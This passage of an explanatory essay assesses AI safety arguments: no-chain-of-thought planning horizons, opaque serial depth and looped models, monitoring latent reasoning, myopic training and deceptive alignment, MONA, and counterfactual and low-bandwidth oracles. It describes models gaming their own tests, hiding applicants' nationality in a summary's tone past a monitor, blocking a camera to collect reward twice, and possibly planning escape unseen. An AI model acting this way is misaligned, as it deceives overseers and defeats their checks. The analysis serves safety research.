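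UK AISI used problems from mathematics competitions to estimate a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, according to OpenAI's system card. These times are how long the problems would take a person, so Astra had about an even chance of solving a half-hour problem in a single forward pass.

The institute cautions that contamination may have inflated the estimate. If Astra's training data included the problems or close variants, Astra could have recalled some answers without working them out. But contamination would explain the gap between the models only if it helped Astra much more than Sol.

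*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks covering mathematics, science, puzzles, programming and other subjects. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left the curve nearly flat, and fitting it to the short-answer tasks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The evaluators thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had saturated gave 9.2 minutes.

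They settled on a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes, which matches UK AISI's result. The match offers limited reassurance because the range depends heavily on invented zeros. When a commenter asked what justified the zeros, the reply was that Astra does poorly on some much shorter puzzles and that the real data alone aren't enough to produce an informative curve.

The scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence that something changed. All of these are without a chain of thought:

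| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract grid puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London (planning a sequence of moves) | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Tower of London and chess both reward looking several moves ahead, so some planning that used to need text may now happen inside the network. Astra might instead be recognising familiar patterns, which would look the same in its outputs. Astra is still weak on Sudoku and KenKen, which often require a solver to try a number, find a contradiction and go back.

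A 50% horizon is also a poor measure of what a model cannot do. On the curve that gave 18.7 minutes, Astra's 80% horizon was 1.5 minutes. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, it also implies a one-in-five chance of success on tasks of nearly four hours. That end of the curve rests on the imaginary benchmarks, so the exact figure is unreliable. But a model that succeeds at a task one time in five is capable of it, especially if it can try again.

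Two commenters considered how much unwritten planning would be too much. One thought that even four minutes' worth was enough for a model to consider escaping and look for innocent-looking ways to explore the idea, and that an agent could repeat this throughout a long task. The other thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too little for a model to evade good monitors or copy itself out, if companies were moderately competent, but found the trend extremely worrying. Schulz's capability premise requires a measurement of how much planning an escape would take, which neither commenter had.

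The researchers who built the 37 benchmarks used data up to April 2026 to predict that no-CoT horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If either estimate of Astra's horizon is roughly right, Astra is years ahead of that forecast.

OpenAI says it has no current plans to let users turn off Astra's reasoning. But the model can still write no reasoning when it has the choice, as in the attacks on the storage server.

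### Text that means nothing

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether models could use meaningless text. They gave 13 models four-digit multiplication and nested arithmetic problems, with ten worked examples in each prompt, and required an immediate answer. In one condition, they put the numbers from 1 to 100 between each question and its answer. The filler was always the same, so it carried no information about the problem.

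Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on arithmetic but only one point on multiplication. GLM-5, an open-weight model, showed no significant gain on either task. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the most, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler directly through its interface, which may have biased the sample.

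Opus 4.5 received a second instruction to write "N/A" in place of the product whenever the correct answer met a hidden condition, such as being odd. With filler, it did so in 44.5% of the cases where it should have, compared with 33.5% without filler, and its multiplication was no less accurate. Nothing in the output showed whether the model had checked the condition.

This falls well short of hidden planning. A product is odd only if both of its factors are odd, so the model could have checked the condition without multiplying. On two harder conditions, the filler made no significant difference. The gains were also small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning, and training one open-weight model to use filler didn't produce a lasting benefit. In one setting with that model, filler helped even when the network couldn't use those positions to process the question, so extra processing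 can't fully explain the benefit.

An evaluation without chain of thought (CoT) may miss part of what a model can do if it doesn't include filler tokens. With 500 filler tokens, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 points from its baseline of 77.1%, but ten filler tokens lowered its score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14.2 points. Evaluators who want a model's best no-CoT performance therefore have to try several kinds and lengths of filler.

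### Opaque serial depth

Filler tokens let a network compute at more positions in parallel, but they don't give it more consecutive steps. Many plans need consecutive steps, because each move depends on the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) therefore proposed measuring opaque serial depth, the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through an interpretable bottleneck such as a written token.

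Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has worked out a specific version. It treats the network as a circuit of simple gates, each of which takes two numbers and produces one, and counts the gates along the longest path with no readable text on it. For a standard transformer, the result is roughly:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is how many numbers the network carries for each token, the sequence length is how many tokens it is working with, and the brackets mean rounding up. Logarithms appear because gates with two inputs can add numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, so adding 8,192 numbers takes 13 rounds.

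For a model with 100 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a sequence of 131,072 tokens, the two logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86.

| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100 × 86 | 8,600 |
| The same layers, run twice for each token | 2 × 8,600 | 17,200 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps passed on as numbers | 1,000 × 8,600 | 8,600,000 |

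The standard model's depth stays at 8,600 if it writes 1,000 words of reasoning, stores notes in text or exchanges written messages with other agents, because every written token is a bottleneck. Making the model bigger in the usual ways changes its depth little. Doubling the sequence length, for example, adds only 100. Among open-weight models that write out their chain of thought, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any company's private model had more than twice that.

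Redwood defines "readable" broadly. The model must have learned to produce the tokens by imitating material that people can understand, and developers must not have added new kinds of output or turned the tokens into a code for something else. Text that meets these conditions counts even if reinforcement learning has made it hard to follow. A developer can therefore calculate the depth from the architecture and the training plan before training starts, but can't tell from it whether a model has begun to write less or to use euphemisms.

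Depth limits how many consecutive steps a model can take unseen, but we can't infer from it what the model can achieve in those steps. Better training could lengthen a model's no-CoT horizon even if its depth stayed at 8,600. A developer who wants to argue that a model can't plan an attack silently would need both the depth, to show that the architecture doesn't allow a large number of unseen steps, and the horizon, to show what the model can do within that limit.

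### Loops and latent reasoning

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends each token through some of the same layers more than once before it produces any output. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model with 22 layers. It feeds the numbers from the last layer back into the first and runs all 22 again, so it does about as much computation per token as a 44-layer model but stores the weights of only 22 layers. Another model, Ouro, runs 48 layers four times.

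Looping can also make better use of computation. One study that Raschka discusses compared looped and ordinary models matched for computation, and estimated that the looped ones needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same quality.

A looped model can still write a chain of thought, because the loops only add computation before each token. Latent reasoning is a bigger change, because the reasoning steps are no longer text. This explains the difference between 17,200 and 8.6 million in the table. But the size of the difference depends on the number of loops. The operator of one experimental model can choose 8, 32 or 64, and enough loops would make a single token's computation very deep.

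*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) examines whether reasoning steps can still be monitored when they leave no text. It compares versions of a small Llama model that answered directly, reasoned in text or reasoned in numbers (latent reasoning). They solved 25.5%, 61.9% and about 56% of grade-school mathematics problems respectively, so the latent reasoning did help the model solve problems.

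The team then added a hint to each question, in which the user suggested the correct answer, and trained the models further to rely on it. A monitor had to work out whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Some monitors read text, including attempts to translate the latent steps into words. Another monitor, called a probe, was a small classifier trained on the model's activations.

Latent reasoning was not always harder to monitor than written reasoning. The probe performed most consistently across tasks and kinds of reasoning. Monitors that read written reasoning could match the probe in mathematics, where a model that copies the hint often produces working that doesn't lead to its answer. Monitors trained on the translated latent steps also did well in mathematics, but not on commonsense questions, where many lines of reasoning could support the same answer.

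This result is encouraging for people who hope to monitor activations, but it may not extend to dangerous plans. The model had one billion parameters, and the researchers had labelled examples to train their probe on because they had created the behaviour themselves. A developer worried that a model might plan to escape has few real examples to train on, perhaps none. The probe also detects only whether one known influence was at work, so the organiser in Leeds couldn't use it to list the trains that the assistant rejected.

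### What lowered Astra's monitorability?

Two days before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) also states that OpenAI used the method for part of the model. According to Kahn, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues replied that they had limited the method's looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Their reply comes close to confirming the report, but Kahn paraphrases it rather than quoting it.

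In the statement that Raschka quotes, Pachocki says the "depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He doesn't mention loops. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it and that an ordinary model with twice as many layers would also fit the statement. The training section of Astra's system card doesn't describe the architecture.

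If Pachocki is right, Astra does not do thousands of latent reasoning steps between one word and the next, and its depth would be nearer the second row of the table than the third. But Redwood considers even a doubling of depth significant, equivalent to years of growth in ordinary models. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, not Sol, so we can't tell from his statement how much the depth changed between the two models whose monitorability OpenAI compared.

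Redwood says the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Depth is a plausible cause because a network that can take more steps before producing each token needs to write fewer of them down.

Raschka favours a simpler explanation, that more capable models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much harder to interpret because it uses fewer tokens.

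The comparison with Luna shows that reasoning can get shorter without a change of architecture, but OpenAI found that Astra's shorter chains of thought often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Raschka's explanation is about the cause of the decline, so it could be correct even if the decline is serious.

OpenAI has more evidence than its critics, but its published conclusion is narrow. It is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the rise in Astra's CoT controllability. OpenAI doesn't say the same in the system card about shorter reasoning or no-CoT capability. Pachocki more broadly expects monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", which he has promised to explain.

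One experiment on a related design shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Researchers gave a one-billion-parameter model access to its own final internal state from the previous token. It wrote shorter reasoning on a mathematics test with no loss of accuracy, but the effect disappeared after they trained it to follow instructions. They didn't check whether a larger ordinary model would also have shortened its reasoning. To settle the question for Astra, OpenAI would need to compare looped and unlooped models with similar training and similar overall ability.

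Several experts Kahn interviewed worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications. One candidate would be a cap on opaque serial depth, which companies could calculate before training.

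Such a cap would keep models out of the third row of the table. If greater depth caused most of Astra's decline, the cap might also reverse some of it. If Raschka and Pachocki are right, no-CoT capability will keep rising even in models under the cap, and developers will have to keep testing whether the capability premise holds.

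## Do claims based on myopia survive?

A developer who can't show that a model is too weak to plan ahead might instead argue that training gave it no reason to. This argument from myopia, or short-sightedness, doesn't depend on the model's capabilities being limited, so it can still hold if models become able to do more without writing out intermediate steps.

People use "myopic" to describe both a training signal and a model's goal. Anyone with access to the training code can check whether the signal rewards only the present answer, but they can't tell from the code what goal the trained model has, and the model's behaviour in use depends on that goal.

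### How short-sighted training can produce a far-sighted model

Suppose a developer trains the Leeds assistant by rating each shortlist as soon as it appears. A model that aims only to produce a good shortlist gets high ratings, but so does one that aims to make the organiser depend on it for years, because good shortlists serve that aim too. The developer can't use the ratings to tell the two models apart while their shortlists are the same.

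Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe the general version of this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training searches for a network that scores well on a *base objective*, which the developer chooses. If that network itself searches through possible outputs or plans, it is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the standard it uses to compare them is its *mesa-objective*. The developer doesn't choose the mesa-objective, which is whatever standard happened to produce good scores in training.

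In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A model that aims to press the button and a model that aims to light the lamp behave identically. A developer who rewards the light, as in their version, could therefore get a model that aims to press the button, and a developer who rewards only the press could get a model that presses it to light the lamp.

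A toy calculation by Hubinger and colleagues suggests when training would favour a network that does its own searching. Training has *P* units of optimisation to spend. Building a network that can do *x* units of its own search costs *f*(*x*), and training spreads the rest over *N* different kinds of task. Each task then benefits from

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and 10 units of internal search use up 200 of it. With 10 kinds of task, a network without internal search gets 100 units per task and a network with it gets 90. With 100 kinds of task, they get 10 and 18. A general-purpose assistant faces many kinds of task, so on this model it is a likely place for internal search to develop.

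A far-sighted goal is most dangerous if the model also hides it. The paper illustrates this with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The developer wants the robot to reach corner A, but the robot's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. The developer will correct the robot if it goes to B on either of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, it will be corrected and go to A on the other four. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the last three, and the developer sees perfect behaviour throughout training. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*.

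### What defenders of myopic training reply

The robot's strategy works only because its goal covers all five runs. If its goal were only to reach B in the current run, it would go there immediately and the developer would correct it. A model with a wrong but short-sighted goal therefore tends to reveal it during training. Hubinger and colleagues' first condition for deceptive alignment is a goal that extends past the next correction. They say it is "not clear" when training would encourage such a goal, but they think the most likely case is training that requires planning across runs, which myopic training avoids.

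Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that myopic training removes a model's incentive to learn long schemes, because such schemes earn it no extra reward and carrying them out would probably reduce the reward it could otherwise earn. They don't claim that the model will be myopic. If developers have given it a "character" by other means, it may pursue schemes that this training never encouraged. They credit this concern to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a model trained myopically could still learn to optimise over longer periods.

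This concession matters for language models because developers train them in several stages. A model might pick up long-range goals by imitating people who have them, or from reinforcement learning on long tasks, and a final myopic stage would not necessarily remove those goals. The defence is strongest for a system trained myopically from the beginning. If a reasoning model has already learned to complete long projects, we can conclude from myopic training only that the latest stage didn't add or strengthen long-range goals.

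### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

A prediction can change what it predicts. If the organiser in Leeds publishes a forecast that nobody will attend the lecture, people may stay at home. An oracle that earned its reward for accuracy could use this effect to make its own forecasts come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a *counterfactual oracle* that gains nothing by steering its readers. It works like this:

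1. The user asks about a quantity *F* that a program can measure later, such as attendance at the lecture.
2. The oracle outputs a number, *o*.
3. Usually, the program shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. Occasionally, by chance, the program hides the answer from everyone for good. This is an *erasure event*.
5. After an erasure, an automated scorer waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

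The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, so the oracle gets its best expected score by reporting its true expectation. One such rule is minus the squared error. If attendance is equally likely to be 40 or 80, answering 60 gives an expected score of −400, and answering 80 gives −800.

The oracle's reward is zero whenever someone reads its answer, so it can't raise its reward by frightening or flattering the reader. It does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

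Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on this scheme to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. For that company, a public prediction of 10.5 would have come true, so an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have learned to predict 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the published ones.

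That gap is a drawback of the design, since users get a forecast for a world slightly different from theirs, but it can also be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want predictions that lead them to prevent those dangers. An oracle that accounted for their response might predict that nothing will go wrong.

Nobody has to see the oracle's reasoning for any of this to work. It could search through text, through activations or through a million imagined readers, and manipulation would still earn it nothing. The argument has other premises, though:

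- The oracle pursues the reward that its designers defined. If training has given it some other goal that readers could help with, it has a reason to influence them.
- It can't manipulate the automated scorer.
- Its interest ends with the episode, so it doesn't sacrifice reward now for influence later.
- The scorer can check the answer after an erasure. To ask whether a treatment works, people must be ready to test the treatment without having read the oracle's opinion.
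- Nobody puts the same question to another oracle after an erasure. If they did, the first oracle's best answer would have to allow for people reading the second oracle's.

All but the first are facts about the set-up that a careful operator could arrange or check. The first again depends on whether the system's goal matches its training signal, and the erasures do nothing to make them match. In the 2021 paper's variant, erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. Users would not lose real answers, but the guarantee would depend on the system planning with that imagined world as its designers specified.

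The counterfactual oracle is also useful only for questions whose answers can be measured. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, relies instead on a short list of permitted answers. An assistant that plans trips or writes software needs a training signal for actions that people will see and use.

### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would reject if they understood it. At least two of the steps must be necessary for the hack to work.

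Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it. The model learns to choose the step that maximises

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. This is how a model learns to sacrifice a pawn, and also how it learns to tamper with a test it will take later. Under MONA, the model learns to maximise only

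reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much a step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a group or another model, and can think as far ahead as they like, but must judge the step before seeing how it turns out. So the model can still learn to make long-term plans, but only plans whose steps the overseer can recognise as useful in advance. Ought's process supervision also has people judge steps, and MONA adds the rule that later rewards are not credited to earlier steps.

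Suppose the Leeds assistant first writes a feedback form for the speaker and then books the trip. Its reward for the trip depends on the cost and the completed form. An honest form asks whether the speaker arrived rested. The overseer gives it an approval of 1, and the trip that follows earns a reward of 1. A form that asks only whether the speaker arrived gets an approval of 0, but it lets the assistant book the night coach and earn a reward of 3.

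With no discounting, ordinary training adds up the rewards over the whole sequence. The honest route is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and the cheating route 0 + 3 = 3, so the assistant learns to cheat, even though the overseer disapproved of the form. MONA compares the forms on approval alone, 1 against 0, so the assistant learns to write the honest one. Discounting later rewards by a factor γ would have the same effect only if γ were below one-half, since the honest route would then be worth 1 + γ and the cheating route 3γ.

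MONA removes the assistant's incentive to create the useless form, but it doesn't make the assistant honest at the second step. If someone else had already created such a form, booking the night coach would earn 3 and a decent trip 1, so MONA would train the assistant to book the coach.

### Three tests and a follow-up

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In two of the environments, they used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, on tasks with two steps.

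In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rewarded the tests for being correct but not for being thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass, and its measured reward rose while its score on a separate set of good tests stayed low. Under MONA, it earned less measured reward and wrote better code. Models under both methods tried writing overly simple tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

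The second environment had the model summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass the information through the tone of the summary. It wrote that a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little disposable income.

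The monitor read everything the model wrote and imposed almost no penalties. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model had reached about the best score possible without knowing nationality. This supports a claim that doesn't depend on review, because MONA prevented a code that the monitor had missed.

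Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push two boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. Agents that optimised over more steps learned to do this, but the MONA agent never did. Adding noise to the approval signal made it harder for short-sighted agents to finish the task. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate planning distance performed well without cheating.

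MONA lost its benefit when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of a model and based approval on whether that copy made the right decision. The model being trained soon learned again to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the fixed model responded to the tone. Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar problem if an overseer consults a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it looked promising.

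The 2026 follow-up *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by the independent researcher Nathan Heath, examines how the source of approval affects MONA's results. In the original team's released data, agents cheated in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA with perfect approval, which produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of runs. Heath replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best agent trained with these classifiers never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of runs.

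An agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath attributes the failures to too little training. The study does not show whether an imperfect overseer can teach a model to do the task without also teaching it to cheat.

Even with a good overseer, MONA can keep a system from learning some good strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, since no overseer would have approved it. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for later systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, rather than for the systems of early 2025, whose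 tricks developers could still mostly detect and fix.

### When both steps fit into one response

If the assistant writes the form and books the trip in a single response, and training scores that response on its outcome, the overseer no longer has a separate first step to judge.

| How training scores the assistant | Honest form | Useless form | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, ordinary training | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | To cheat |
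| Two steps, MONA (first step only) | 1 | 0 | To be honest |
| One response, outcome only | 1 | 3 | To cheat |
| One response, plus approval from an overseer who can't see the form | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | To cheat |
| One response, with an overseer who sees the form and cancels the reward for the trip | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | To be honest |

If the overseer sees the form but only withholds approval, cheating still scores higher, by 3 to 2, as it did under ordinary training. To prevent this, the overseer has to recognise that the useless form produced the high reward, then cancel the reward or impose a penalty large enough to outweigh it. When the steps were separate, an overseer using MONA didn't have to trace or offset the reward, because any difference in approval was enough to determine the first step.

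MONA limits optimisation across steps but not within one, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In their programming task, a model could cheat in a single step by writing code that recognised each test and printed the expected result, and MONA doesn't protect against that. They argue that single-step tricks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, so developers should make each step no larger than they can accurately evaluate.

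Their definition of a step shows why this is difficult for reasoning models. A step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a chain of thought is part of one step even if it runs to 30,000 tokens and contains a dozen abandoned plans. When Tree of Thoughts searched for Game of 24 solutions, a developer could have trained the model on the rating of each equation and ignored the final result. But a reasoning model rewarded for a correct answer gets credit for the whole search at once.

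However, the claim can survive when the search moves into activations. Suppose the form and the booking remain separate steps, but the assistant works out in its activations that a useless form would lead to a reward of 3. Training still credits the form only with the overseer's approval, so it doesn't reinforce the scheme. The overseer needs to see the form and judge what it is for, but doesn't need to see the reasoning behind it. MONA fails when the change that hides the search also merges two actions that training used to reward separately.

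A developer could try to restore the boundaries by stopping the model after every paragraph of reasoning and having an overseer rate it. The overseer would again need readable text, and Lanham's worry that models will learn to disguise reasoning that people rate poorly would again apply. The overseer also couldn't rate any planning that happens between one token and the next.

The safe size of a step also shrinks as models improve. Farquhar and colleagues say each step should be much smaller than the model would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. A whole program might be a small enough step for a weak model, but a single command could be too large a step for a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws. A developer who relies on MONA therefore needs up-to-date measurements of what the model can do in one step, which is the same evidence that claims of limited capability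 require.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an oracle that would have no goals. The oracle, called Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. An inference machine, which is a neural network, answers questions by estimating probabilities averaged over those theories. If asked whether the night coach will reach Leeds by six, it would give a number such as 0.8. Training would never reward it for anything that happened after it answered.

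The proposal makes several safety claims, and only one of them needs readable steps.

| Claim | What it rests on | Needs readable steps? |
|---|---|---|
| The system gains nothing by changing the world | A fixed training objective with no feedback from real events | No |
| It has no freedom to choose a manipulative answer | Each question has only one best probability | No |
| It is unlikely to contain a hidden agenda | Training favours short theories and leaves little computation to spare | No |
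| It doesn't build up goals over time | It keeps no memory between questions | No |
| It doesn't use its own influence to make predictions come true | Questions can stipulate that its answer has no effect | No |
| People can find out why it gave an answer | Theories and explanations in statements that people can follow and query | **Yes** |

The first three claims rest on the training objective, so hiding the search wouldn't refute them. But they describe a perfect solution to that objective, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the trained network will only approximate it. They expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, and in the meantime would use error estimates and a second system as protection. Even if a network's answers are close to the best ones on every question its developers try, its answer to an untried question could still be far off.

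The claim about a single best answer fails when a question's condition is impossible. The probability of *Y* given *X* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *X*. If *X* is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the objective. Users therefore need to avoid contradictory questions. This also affects the fifth claim, because a question conditioned on "nobody will read this answer" may contradict what the system has learned about the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle avoids this problem because its answers sometimes do go unread.

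Bengio and colleagues calculate that adding 10 bits of instructions to a theory would make its prior probability 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times lower. A theory that included a hidden agenda would have to be much longer than that. Hubinger and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that a preference for short descriptions favours learned optimisers, because a general search procedure is a compact way to handle many cases.

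Bengio and colleagues' penalty applies to the theories, which the world model writes out, while Hubinger and colleagues' argument applies to the network that does the inference. That network could contain a search of its own even if the theory is short. Both groups agree that a tight limit on computation would disadvantage a network that used some of it for a private goal, but Hubinger and colleagues add that the extra computation might be small on complex tasks.

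The lack of memory is a design choice that a user can undo. Anyone who asks the system what an agent should do next, carries out the answer and feeds back the result has built a scaffolded agent around it. Bengio and colleagues discuss this danger and propose using another copy of the system to block harmful questions and answers.

The claim about explanations would fail if the theories stopped being readable, and even as proposed it covers only part of the system. Bengio and colleagues say that the inference machine's more precise answers will "generally remain uninterpretable", much as a physicist can judge how water will pour without being able to explain how. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but these, like the chains of thought that monitors read, can be sound without being what produced the answer.

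The design with all these features doesn't exist yet. As a shorter-term measure, Bengio and colleagues plan to fine-tune an existing leading model to explain and estimate the risks of other systems' actions. That model would already have learned to imitate people, and probably to earn rewards, so the claims about a goal-free training objective would not apply to it. Its users would have to rely on testing its estimates and reading its explanations.

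## Do claims based on a narrow action space survive?

A developer who isn't sure what a system can do, or what goal it is pursuing, can still restrict what it is able to output. If every possible output is acceptable, it doesn't matter how the system chose among them. The claim runs:

1. The system can produce only outputs from a set *L*.
2. Every output in *L* is acceptable, whatever the reason for choosing it.
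3. Something outside the system enforces the limit.
4. So the system can't do unacceptable harm through its outputs.

None of these premises is about search, so the claim follows equally well whether the search runs between calls, in written reasoning or in activations. Its weak points are the second and third premises.

### One trip out of 1,024

Unlike their counterfactual oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle may gain from manipulating its readers, but it lacks the means. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would earn its highest reward by escaping, and that at least one message would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle that could write anything would send that message, but the low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of permitted answers, which doesn't include it. In the extreme case, the only permitted answers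 are "yes" and "no", and neither is at all likely to get the oracle released.

Suppose the organiser in Leeds has 32 trains and 32 hotels to choose from. An ordinary program combines them into 1,024 trips, and the organiser checks them all, which takes about 17 hours at a minute each. The assistant then returns a number from 1 to 1,024. Because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the number conveys at most 10 bits, as much as ten yes-or-no answers. This limit holds no matter how many hotel reviews the assistant has read or how far ahead it has planned, and the number always refers to a trip that the organiser has already accepted.

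Here the vetting protects the organiser more than the small number of bits does. A number that picks one of 1,024 untested drugs also conveys 10 bits, and it could kill the person who acts on it. When nobody can vet every answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, though that estimate is partly a guess about the reader.

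Vetting the parts separately isn't enough, because harmless parts can make a dangerous whole. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that people trust messages of up to 5 bits and want to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. These people could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest, but if neither oracle gets its reward until both have answered, the two can collude. People can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first half before they run the second oracle. The Leeds trips have a more ordinary version of the problem. A train that arrives at midnight and a hotel that locks its doors at eleven are each acceptable on their own, but a speaker booked on both will be locked out.

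An oracle that answers many questions could also spread a message across its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore call it crucial that the oracle aims only at the reward for its next output. The claim depends on this myopia premise once people ask more than one question.

Some harms appear only in the pattern of a system's choices, even if the system is sending no message. In the loan task that Farquhar and colleagues used to test MONA, the final output was to accept or reject an applicant. Either answer is acceptable to a bank in a single case, but rejecting every English applicant would not be, and limiting the system to those two answers wouldn't prevent it.

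### Choices that make themselves correct

People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can affect what it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a list of companies and the question of whose shares will do best over the next week. The oracle's reward is

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r* is the rank of the one it named. With five companies, naming the best performer earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0.

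Suppose company A's shares would rise by 5% and company B's by 4% if the oracle gave no answer. If investors respond to the answer by pushing the named company up another half a point, naming B brings it only to 4.5%, and A is still the right answer. If they push it up three points, naming B brings it to 7%, above A's 5%. The oracle then earns the full reward for naming either company, so the reward no longer determines which one it names.

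Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still the best one for it to give. They think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. This does no harm if people would accept any outcome the oracle could name. But someone who asks for a forecast usually cares which outcome happens, and may not have considered that the oracle could bring about a different one.

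### When the model writes the options

The organiser's 17 hours of checking worked because an ordinary program had written the list. If the assistant writes it, the organiser has to read 1,024 pieces of the assistant's text before the narrow choice begins. In practice the assistant would write a shortlist of three, which makes the larger choice and leaves only the final one to the organiser. If a friend's company owns all three hotels, it gets the booking whichever one the organiser picks.

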